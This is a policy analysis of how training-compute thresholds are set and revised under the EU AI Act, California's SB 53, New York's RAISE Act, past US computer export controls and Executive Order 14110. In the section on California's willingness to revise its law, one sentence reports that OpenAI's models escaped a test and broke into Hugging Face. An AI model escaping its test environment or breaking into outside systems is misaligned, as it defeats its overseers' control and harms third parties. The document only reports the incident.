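If the projection is right, a threshold of 10^26 already covers more than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues wanted to capture, little more than a year after they recommended it. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because Epoch AI counts every model ever released, including any since withdrawn, while the study concerns the leading models of each period. Still, if the Commission started a delegated act in January 2027, the new threshold would be close to needing revision when it took effect.

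Forecasts of how many models will exceed the 10^25 threshold vary widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. The JRC study's confidence intervals, for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, run from 25 models to 2,007, which is too wide a range for planning a regulator's staffing.

### Whether to raise, keep or lower it

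The best argument for raising the threshold is that the leading models now use far more compute than it specifies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts them at roughly 10^27 operations, 100 times the EU number, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks was criticising a proposal for an American threshold of 10^25, which could burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors, but the same comparison applies to the EU's threshold. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a new model trained with a hundredth of the leaders' compute will rarely have them.

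Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. That is about one person for each model on Epoch AI's old list. With 300 models, each person would have about eight to evaluate.

One argument against raising the threshold is that a model does not become safer because a competitor has built a larger one. Raising it would also shift the burden of proof from developers to the Commission, which has to make the case for designating any model below the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 would mean more work for the 36 staff if, for example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be good at cyberattacks, because they would have to justify designating it.

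Those who want to keep the threshold at 10^25 can point out that enforcement has barely started. The study lists evaluations that consistently find little risk as one reason to raise the threshold, but the Commission has had the power to demand evaluations for only four months. Companies have also prepared for the current threshold.

But even with the threshold fixed at 10^25, more models pass it every month as training runs grow, and the stricter duties spread to companies that the legislature may not have been thinking of. Predictability is a good reason to announce changes early but a weaker reason to make none, especially when a Commission spokesperson has already said that the threshold should change over time.

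The argument for lowering the threshold is that training algorithms are improving. If these improvements have continued to have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a capability that took 10^25 operations to reach in December 2023 takes about 6 × 10^23 today. Anyone concerned with what a model can do, rather than how it ranks against other models, should therefore want the threshold to fall too.

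However, a threshold of 6 × 10^23 would be unmanageable because it would cover the largest of the models that the Commission's guidelines give as examples of ordinary general-purpose AI. Designating the few small models that are unusually capable would take far less work, although the Commission first has to find out about them.

Raising the threshold and lowering it serve different aims and lead to very different values. The table starts from 10^25 in December 2023 and applies each trend for three years.

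| Aim | Trend | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay level with the frontier | Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year | 6.4 × 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^27 |
| Stay at the same level of ability | Compute needed halves every nine months | 6.3 × 10^23 |

The two results differ by a factor of at least 1,000, so better measurements of either trend won't settle the matter. Erben and colleagues ask which aim the EU has but leave the answer to policymakers. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, which favours keeping the threshold level with the frontier. On that reading, the Commission has good grounds to raise it, and 10^26 is a modest request. A higher threshold would also require the Commission to designate models more actively, but the February list suggests it was not planning to work on the criteria for doing so.

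### A higher number leaves the count as it is

Whatever number the Commission chooses, developers will have to work out which operations count toward it. For example, a developer might use 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and the same amount for RL, and train on a fifth of the rollout tokens. If it counts only pre-training and the RL updates, the total is about 8.3 × 10^25, below a threshold of 10^26. Including all the rollouts raises the total to 1.2 × 10^26, which is above that threshold.

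Such disputes could become more common at a higher threshold, because the companies training models of that size also spend the most on RL. The 30% margin for estimates would also grow. At a threshold of 10^26, it would be 3 × 10^25 operations, three times today's threshold.

Outsiders also have few ways to check the figures. The civil society letter that Uuk describes points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asks the EU to become able to verify claims about compute. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring developers to report two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model's design, so that the AI Office can investigate when the two differ.

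The industry paper that asked for a threshold of 10^26 also noted that there was no standard method for measuring compute, and recommended that the AI Office support international work on one. The Commission had not asked the European standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). If the Commission raised the threshold now, developers close to the new number would rely on the July 2025 guidelines to count their compute, and those guidelines do not mention rollouts.

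## Review of the definitions in California and New York

Unlike the Commission's guidelines, California's SB 53 names reinforcement learning in its counting rule, and New York has copied the rule almost word for word. In both states, only the legislature can change the rule. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and recommend whether to update it. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

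### What counts towards 10^26

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Under the definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

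California's definition counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, which could matter for RL. A developer can generate rollouts using integer arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. The developer could argue that these rollouts don't count under the EU's AI Act, which counts only floating-point operations, but it couldn't argue this under California's definition.

SB 53 doesn't mention rollouts, but it's hard to see how "computing for" reinforcement learning could exclude them, since RL works by reinforcing the attempts a model makes. Suppose every figure in the earlier example of a model just under the EU threshold were ten times larger. Pre-training and the RL updates would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold, but including all the rollouts would bring the total to 1.06 × 10^26, which is over it. To stay under, a developer would have to argue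 that a model is "trained" only when its parameters change. That reading is strained, because the law's sentence lists RL as a whole.

Synthetic data is a harder case because SB 53, unlike Recital 111 of the AI Act, doesn't mention it. The word "include" suggests that California's list is not complete, so a court could add to it. But generating text for a model to learn from is neither a training run nor a modification of a model, so a developer could reasonably leave that compute out of its count.

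| Compute used to | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-train the model | Counts | Named |
| Update the model during RL | Counts | Named, as part of RL |
| Generate rollouts, including discarded ones | Counts, by analogy with synthetic data | Probably counts, as part of RL |
| Grade rollouts with a reward model | Probably counts | Probably counts, as part of RL |
| Train the reward model | Excluded | Unclear |
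| Generate private synthetic data for pre-training | Counts | Unclear |
| Train the teacher model in distillation | Excluded | Probably doesn't count |

The statute also gives no method for estimating the total and no accepted margin of error. A Californian developer at 9.6 × 10^25 operations therefore can't rely on a margin like the Commission's 30%. If the Attorney General sued, a court would have to decide what the statute's wording means, and the penalty could reach $1 million.

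### Models built on another company's model

The total includes the original training run even if another company carried it out. Curl (2025) worries in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that this could cover companies nobody had in mind. Airbnb uses Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might count as a frontier developer. Airbnb might not know that it did, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

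The definition of "frontier developer" makes this less likely than Curl suggests. It covers a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to pass the threshold. On the most natural reading, the developer itself has to supply the compute, so Airbnb would not be a frontier developer unless its own fine-tuning took more than 10^26 operations.

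That reading can leave a frontier model with no frontier developer to carry the duties. Suppose one company releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company adds 5 × 10^25 operations of RL. The result is a frontier model because it took 1.4 × 10^26 operations, but neither company is a frontier developer because neither used more than 10^26. As companies spend more on RL for models they didn't pre-train, as Cursor has done, this could become a common way to fall outside the law, whether or not they intend it.

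Curl proposes counting all the compute behind a model but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in AI development. That would close the gap without covering Airbnb, but it would require deciding what counts as a substantial AI business. Curl also suggests that the Department of Technology may need to count the teacher's compute when a company distils a large model into a smaller one. Both recommendations are sensible, but Curl says the Department can update the definition itself, and it has no power to do so.

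### The yearly review

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the Department to assess recent evidence and recommend "whether and how to update" three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Large frontier developers, which have heavier duties, are those whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

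California's Department can recommend changing the sentence on how compute is counted, because that sentence is part of the definition of a frontier model. It can clearly advise on the threshold, the list of activities and even whether to use compute at all, but it can't put its advice into effect. The European Commission's power over the count, by contrast, is uncertain, given the argument about Article 51(3).

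It must take five factors into account:

| Factor | What it means for counting RL |
|---|---|
| Similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations | A federal definition could largely settle the recommendation |
| Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies | Labs know how much RL they do, but may not want to tell the public |
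| Whether a developer can know before training or deployment that the law will cover it | Favours pre-training, which developers plan in advance; they may continue RL for as long as it helps |
| How complicated it is to decide who is covered | Counts against separate rules for rollouts, grading and updates |
| Whether outsiders can verify the answer | Counts against figures that appear only in a developer's own logs |

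The first factor also requires the Department to align its recommendation with any definition adopted in a federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. A federal agency's choice about how to count RL could therefore influence California's. The EU's threshold falls outside this factor because the AI Act is a foreign law, not an international standard, but the Department may still consider it.

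The last three factors resemble a list in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The report compares possible thresholds by how early a developer can determine them, how easy they are to measure and whether outsiders can verify them. On their own, these three factors favour counting only pre-training compute, which would be simple and predictable but would miss much of the compute that developers have added since 2024. The Department only has to consider the factors, so it can still recommend a more complicated count if it thinks the greater accuracy justifies the complexity.

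The statute is clearer than the AI Act about the aim of a revision, which is that the definition of a frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This is the relative aim discussed for the EU threshold, and it implies a threshold that rises as training runs grow. If the leading models take roughly 10^27 operations to train, as David Sacks estimates, the Department has good grounds to recommend a threshold several times the current one.

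A review that followed the statute's wording would tend to raise the threshold, but the legislators who approved the review expected reasons to lower or replace it. In its September 2025 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. It also expected that the Department might recommend criteria based on what models can do.

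California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The legislators seem to have meant the definition to track the leading models, and a separate law to deal with cheap but dangerous ones. But nobody has the specific job of proposing that law.

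### What the Department has done so far

The Department collected written comments through an online form with a field for each of the three definitions. It reviewed only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. It also planned information sessions on how to submit comments.

On the form, the California Department of Technology told people not to include confidential or proprietary information, and reserved the right to publish every response under the sender's name. This is good practice for a public consultation, but the share of compute that leading labs spend on RL is the kind of information they treat as confidential, so the Department probably had to work without it. SB 53 doesn't give the Department any power to demand figures either. Developers send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and employees can report dangers to the Attorney General.

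The Department does not appear to have published draft recommendations by early December 2026, and the statute doesn't require a draft. The state's register of agency reports (State of California, *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) lists a due date every January from 2027 to 2039 and showed no report filed as of August 2026.

On 18 November the Government Operations Agency, to which the Department belongs, published its own recommendations for strengthening AI law. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The announcement doesn't mention the compute threshold. Standards for every company would not need a threshold, but lawmakers would still have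 to define the "powerful AI models" that independent bodies would oversee.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, also leaves open who should be covered. It lists this among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. For now a poor choice would do limited harm, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, and the $500 million revenue test exempts smaller companies from the heavier duties. It would do more harm if the state attached mandatory testing or shutdown orders to the same definition.

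### How rule-making became advice

The Department's advisory role is a much weaker form of a mechanism proposed in SB 1047. In the version of the bill that the California Assembly analysed, the Frontier Model Division would have set the threshold. The later text from the California Legislature gave that power to the Government Operations Agency. The agency would have had to update the definition of a covered model by regulation by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models.

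If the agency had missed the bill's deadline for adopting a regulation, the definition in the bill would have stayed in force until the agency adopted one, so developers would still have had a threshold.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. In his veto message, he also called adaptability "critical" and insisted that any effective framework keep pace with the technology. The expert group took up the point in June 2025, advising policymakers to make sure they could both update the numbers in a law and "change the metrics altogether".

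Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, at first followed this advice in SB 53. The July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version that applied to "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General's regulations would have defined the term, with yearly updates. If the Attorney General adopted none, the 10^26 threshold would have remained. Wiener said he wanted the law to keep up with technological developments.

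This power was wide enough that the Attorney General could have written a complete counting rule, including how to treat rollouts and synthetic data. An ordinary California regulation needs at least 45 days of public comment and then a legal review of up to 30 working days, so a correction could have taken a few months.

The power was also limited, because the regulation could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General concluded that poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk, he or she could only report to the Legislature with a proposal. So even under the July text, a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply would have stayed outside the law until legislators acted. California later gave up this power, which was mainly a power to raise the threshold or refine the count.

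By 5 September the bill no longer included the power. The Committee's September analysis lists its removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same package raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA opposed it unless it was amended.

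The Committee did not record any objections specific to the Attorney General's power. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill more generally to lobbying by the technology industry. One plausible objection is that the Attorney General would have decided who the law covered and then sued them under it. A more principled argument concerns how much of a law's scope legislators should let an agency decide. But the Committee's explanation was plainly about opposition. When it met on 11 September, the amendments had been in print for less than a week, and it warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

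The five factors are almost unchanged from the July analysis, which lists them for the Attorney General without the instruction to align with federal definitions. The Department therefore conducts much the same review that the Attorney General would have, but submits it to the Legislature instead of writing a regulation.

### From a report to a changed law

The Legislature doesn't have to respond to the Department's report or vote on it. If it does nothing, the definition stays as it is. A legislator who agrees with a recommendation has to put it in a bill, which then goes through both houses and to the governor like any other.

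The table assumes that the Department reports on the last permitted day and that a legislator introduces a bill when the Legislature returns on 4 January 2027. Under the urgency procedure, a bill takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house, which is 27 senators and 54 Assembly members.

| Step | Ordinary bill | Urgency bill |
|---|---|---|
| Department's report | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
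| Bill introduced | 4 January | 4 January |
| First committee hearing, after the usual 30-day wait | From 4 February | From 4 February |
| Both houses pass it | By about 10 September | Possibly in spring |
| Governor's decision | By about 10 October | Normally within 12 days |
| New definition applies | 1 January 2028 | On signature |

SB 53 followed the ordinary legislative route. Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, as the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025) shows. It became law on 29 September and took effect on 1 January 2026, and Alston & Bird give the same dates. A bill to change one number would be far simpler, but it would also have to wait until 1 January to take effect unless it won two-thirds support. That level of support is achievable, since the Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none.

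On the ordinary timetable, the first recommendation becomes law on the day the second report is due. Training compute at the frontier was growing four- to fivefold a year when Erben and colleagues wrote. At that rate, a threshold set to match the frontier in January 2027 would be about four to five times too low when it took effect in January 2028. The public comments would be even more out of date, since compute would grow about 9- to 13-fold between the close of the consultation in June 2026 and January 2028. The Department could allow for this growth by recommending a formula or a higher number than it needs at the time, though a forecast that far ahead could easily be wrong.

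Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which is sceptical of regulation, makes the same complaint. It cites research finding that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, and predicts that California will have to update its law repeatedly, with the Department trying to persuade legislators each time. At that rate, a year of better algorithms reduces the compute needed by only about 40%, so the delay matters less than the growth of training runs does. Still, an annual review is of limited use if legislators are willing to reopen the law only occasionally.

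California's legislators may be willing to revise the law in 2027. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In early December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow the development of AI and manage its risks (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). Such a bill could include a new definition or restore the rule-making power that the 2025 amendments removed. A definition with a new number seems easier to pass, because everyone can see in advance whom it would cover.

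### New York's office can make rules, but for what?

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would soon amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendment, signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the Act's main article with one modelled on California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

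Jones Walker noted that New York's old definition explicitly covered knowledge distillation. The new definition, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), uses California's 10^26 threshold and the same sentence on how to count compute, and doesn't mention distillation. A student model with a large teacher is therefore covered only if its own training passes the threshold. New York dropped a provision that addressed one of the better-known loopholes to match California, which may be reasonable for companies that operate in both states but doesn't help people worried about distilled models.

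New York matched California's text but not its institutions, and created an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office's full power, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), is to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this broad rulemaking authority, which is accurate for reporting. But the section doesn't mention the definitions, and a rule that replaced 10^26 with another number would change the Act rather than implement it.

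The office could probably adopt a rule confirming that "computing for" reinforcement learning in the counting sentence includes rollouts and grading, because that would explain words already in the statute. It could perhaps also prescribe a method for estimating the total. A rule adding synthetic data would be riskier, since the legislature left it off the list and the courts limit how much policy an agency can make under this kind of general power. No California agency has a comparable power over SB 53's definitions.

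The office could also gather the information that California's Department lacks. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement in whatever form the office prescribes, with "all the information required by the office", and renew it every two years. The office could ask for compute broken down into pre-training, RL updates and rollouts, or require the figures under its reporting power. This would help only with companies that already accept that the law covers them, because a developer that believes its compute is below the threshold, at 9.6 × 10^25, does not file a statement.

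New York's procedure for recommending changes is looser than California's. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, requires the office to write a yearly report from 1 January 2028 that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any". The office can recommend changes to any part of the Act, but it doesn't have to examine the definitions, consult anyone about them or weigh particular factors. It sends the report to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior members of two committees. As in California, the legislature then decides whether to make the changes.

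In New York, a bill passed by an ordinary majority can take effect immediately, while California requires a two-thirds vote for that. New York's legislature replaced the definition in the RAISE Act only about three months after Governor Hochul signed the act, before the original definition had applied to anyone.

The two states now use the same wording but have no mechanism to keep it the same. If California adopts a new threshold in 2027, New York's will stay at 10^26 until its own legislature acts. The definitions could also diverge without any amendment. New York's office might decide by rule that all rollouts count, while a California court, in a case brought by the Attorney General, reads the same words more narrowly. A developer with a model near 10^26 would then be a frontier developer in one state but not the other. The simplest way for a developer to avoid that is to use the larger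 count in both states, and a cautious company will probably do so without waiting for either state to decide.

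## Compute definitions set by US executive agencies

New York's office can probably clarify how developers count compute, but it can't change the number. US federal agencies have had wider powers. Between 1992 and 2006, they repeatedly revised a legal measure of computing power used in export controls on powerful computers, eventually replacing the unit as well as the number. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Secretary a similar power over AI models, but President Trump revoked the order before Commerce had finished using that power. Two bills in Congress would create new versions of it, with very different limits.

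### The old measure of a computer

The United States restricts exports of high-performance computers because they can help a country design nuclear weapons or run military operations. Until 2006 it measured them by composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP is a speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations. *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), explained that a higher CTP meant more raw performance in principle but did not show how well a machine would do a particular job.

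The controls mattered most for the countries known as Tier 3, which included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Under rules the Commerce Department issued in 1996, exporters needed a licence to send a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to a military user in one of these countries, or one rated above 7,000 MTOPS to anyone else there.

Congress then added a procedure in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. Section 1211, reprinted in the notes to *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, requires an exporter to notify Commerce before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce or another department involved, such as Defense or Energy, objects within ten days, the exporter needs a licence.

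The President may set a different level, but must send a report to four congressional committees and then wait. The report must cover how easily buyers can get computers between the old and new levels from other countries, all the potential military uses of computers at the new level, and what those uses would mean for national security. The waiting period was originally six months, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Congress shortened it to 60 days in October 2000.

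The waiting period gives Congress time to react, but a new export level doesn't need its approval. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house can't cancel an executive decision on its own. Both houses have to pass a measure and present it to the president, who can veto it. In the EU, by contrast, either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act. To stop a new export level, Congress would have had to pass a law within six months, later shortened to 60 days, probably over the objection of the president who had just proposed the level.

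### Ten years of higher numbers

| Announced | Level | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Export licences |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Export licences |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for others | Licences for Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS for military users, 12,300 for others | Licences for Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS | Advance notices for Tier 3 |
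| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Licences for Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Licences for Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Licences for Tier 3 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS, a new unit | Licences for Tier 3 |

The threshold grew almost a thousandfold in ten years, roughly doubling each year. If it had stayed at the 2,000 MTOPS Congress wrote into the law, it would soon have covered office equipment. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

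Commercial products seem to have driven some of the changes. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite reports that Intel's Itanium chip prompted the 2002 increase. A popular server with 32 of these chips came to 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new level, so companies could sell it to Tier 3 countries without a licence.

The waiting period applied only to the level for advance notices, not to ordinary licence levels, which the executive branch set under its general export powers. According to GAO, President Clinton's increase in the licence level to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 took effect immediately. The notice level announced that February could not take effect until 14 August.

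### GAO's criticism of the reports to Congress

GAO criticised the President's reports for years. In *Export Controls* (1999), it found that the report on that year's increase implied a greater foreign supply of powerful computers than the government's own study supported. In *Export Controls* (2002), it called for a more thorough analysis of the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, which the President had justified mainly by the availability of such computers.

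In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the most detailed of these reviews, GAO concluded that the President's February 2006 report to Congress did not fully meet any of the three requirements in the law. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. At the new level, 28 of them would no longer need a licence, but the President's report didn't mention this. The agencies also couldn't document why they chose 0.75 over the other levels they considered.

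The Defense Department replied that military uses of computers were too numerous and changed too quickly for anyone to list them all. That is a fair objection to the law as Congress wrote it, but GAO answered that the executive branch had never asked Congress to relax the requirement.

The new levels took effect despite the criticism because the Act required a report and a delay but set no standard for the report's quality. In 2002, GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring full compliance before any further change. An updating clause for AI could run into the same problem, because an agency that must explain a new compute threshold has little reason to explain it well if a poor explanation has no consequences.

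In *Export Controls* (2000), GAO also called the whole system ineffective because it controlled individual machines. Whatever performance level the government set, a country could buy many computers below it and link them into a cluster that exceeded it.

### Replacing the unit in 2006

By the early 2000s, CTP had become misleading because it included operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had become good at in order to process sound and video. This overstated the scientific capability of ordinary machines by as much as a factor of two, according to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

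CTP also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once and were the machines the government cared about most. If a cheap cluster and a vector machine had the same score, raising the MTOPS threshold could not release the cluster from control without also releasing the vector machine. Counting total training operations has the same weakness when one model gets more of its compute from RL than another.

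The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on long numbers (64 bits or more) and gives each processor a weight:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak speed in trillions of operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, and the result is expressed in weighted teraFLOPS (WT). With the licensing threshold at 0.75 WT, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while a cluster of non-vector processors needed one above 2.5 trillion.

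BIS called the 0.3 weight a "rough approximation" of how the two types of processor compared over a representative range of applications. The government could base it on tests of real machines. A regulator could in principle weight RL operations the same way, counting each as several pre-training operations, but the weight would be harder to find. A vector processor keeps its advantage from year to year, whereas the gain from an RL operation depends on how much RL the model has already had.

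Changing the unit took far longer than changing the threshold. People had been suggesting alternatives to CTP since 1999. The Defense and Energy departments carried out their assessment in 2004, and in April 2005 the United States proposed the new level to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls. The group agreed in December 2005, the President reported to Congress on 3 February 2006, and the rule took effect on 24 April. By comparison, the increase to 190,000 MTOPS took effect two months after its announcement.

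BIS then had to convert all the remaining levels in the export regulations from MTOPS to WT, and there was no fixed ratio between the two units. For each level that had no international equivalent, its staff found a chip with a CTP score close to that level, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up. One level of 6 MTOPS matched the Intel 386, a 1980s processor, and became 0.00001 WT. The staff also found that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" a level for certain licence reviews during earlier increases, so it had remained at 500 MTOPS while the main level rose.

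The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected four errors in the new rule eight days after publishing it. A second notice, *Corrections to Rule that Implemented the New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2007), followed in March 2007, and a third, *Additional Corrections to the Rule That Implemented the New Formula* (2007), in June. Exporters therefore could not fully rely on the text for more than a year.

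Congress never changed the statute, and section 1211 still lets the President establish a new "composite theoretical performance level". McLoughlin and Fergusson warned in January 2006 that the new unit might therefore need the approval of Congress. The President reported the new level under section 1211 anyway, as if the power to change the number included the power to change what it measured. The European Commission would need a similarly broad reading of Article 51(3) of the AI Act to redefine training compute.

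Nobody seems to have challenged the President's reading in court, but that doesn't make it a strong precedent. Industry had asked for a better unit, GAO had recommended considering one, and the new level mostly freed companies from having to get licences. A developer would have much more reason to sue if a new counting rule placed extra duties on it.

After the new unit was in place, the government resumed changing the threshold. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* shows that the Wassenaar states agreed to a higher APP level in December 2009 and that the President's report reached Congress 14 months later, on 7 February 2011. At the four- to fivefold yearly growth that Erben and colleagues described, frontier AI training compute would grow by a factor of about 5 to 6.5 in that time.

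### The power in the 2023 executive order

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government on their most powerful AI models and computing clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. Under section 4.2(b), the Secretary of Commerce had to write the technical conditions that decided which models and clusters the duty covered, and then revise them "as needed on a regular basis". The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

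The Secretary's power to set "technical conditions" was wider than the Commission's power under Article 51(3). The conditions could include a number of operations, a list of activities that count towards that number, a method of estimation, or a test of what the model can do. The Secretary could therefore have written a rule for rollouts without raising the question of whether a rollout is part of a "threshold".

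The order also set interim conditions, which applied until the Secretary defined others. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data (such as DNA) with more than 10^23. They also covered any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second whose machines were in a single data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

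The order's interim conditions let the reporting duty start before Commerce had done any technical work. Commerce had 90 days to begin requiring reports, which was too short to propose a definition, take comments and publish a final one. Harned saw the provision for updates as a way to keep the order current as the leading models advanced.

### What Commerce proposed in September 2024

BIS published its proposed reporting rule on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order. The rule would have required companies to answer questions every quarter if they had carried out a large training run or acquired a large cluster, or if they planned to do either within six months.

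| Subject | Interim condition in the order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run using more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | No separate threshold |
| Connections within a large cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
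| Speed of a large cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |

The proposed rule kept the order's main threshold of 10^26 operations but applied it to a training run instead of a model, which could have changed the count. Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 6 × 10^25 for RL. The order would have covered the model because its total was 1.2 × 10^26 operations. But if pre-training and RL were separate runs, neither passed 10^26, and the developer could have argued that the proposed rule didn't apply.

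BIS defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave RL from human feedback as an example. This made it clear that RL was training, but not whether a developer had to add together the compute used in each stage. The ambiguity made little difference in 2024, because RL usually took little compute, but it would have mattered more as developers used more compute for RL. A final rule might well have resolved it.

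BIS asked for comments on the thresholds but did not propose a review date, a formula or a list of factors for changing them. Because the numbers would have been in the text of the regulation, BIS would have had to amend it to change them. The duty to update the thresholds "on a regular basis" would have remained in the order, and the proposed rule did not define "regular".

Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his new policy. The interim conditions applied for the almost 15 months that the order was in force, and nobody used the power to update them.

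A final rule would have been harder to remove, because Commerce would have had to repeal it separately and give reasons. Without one, the president ended both the reporting duty and the power to revise it with one signature. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later administration could have started again, but it would not have been required to. BIS's January 2025 export rule on model weights had a different legal basis and its own method of adjusting a compute threshold.

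*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends pairing any compute threshold with a mechanism for updating it. The order had one that was, on paper, among the most flexible ever written, but it depended on a single agency finishing a rule within one presidency.

### A Senate bill that requires the approval of Congress

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them. A developer that didn't comply would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

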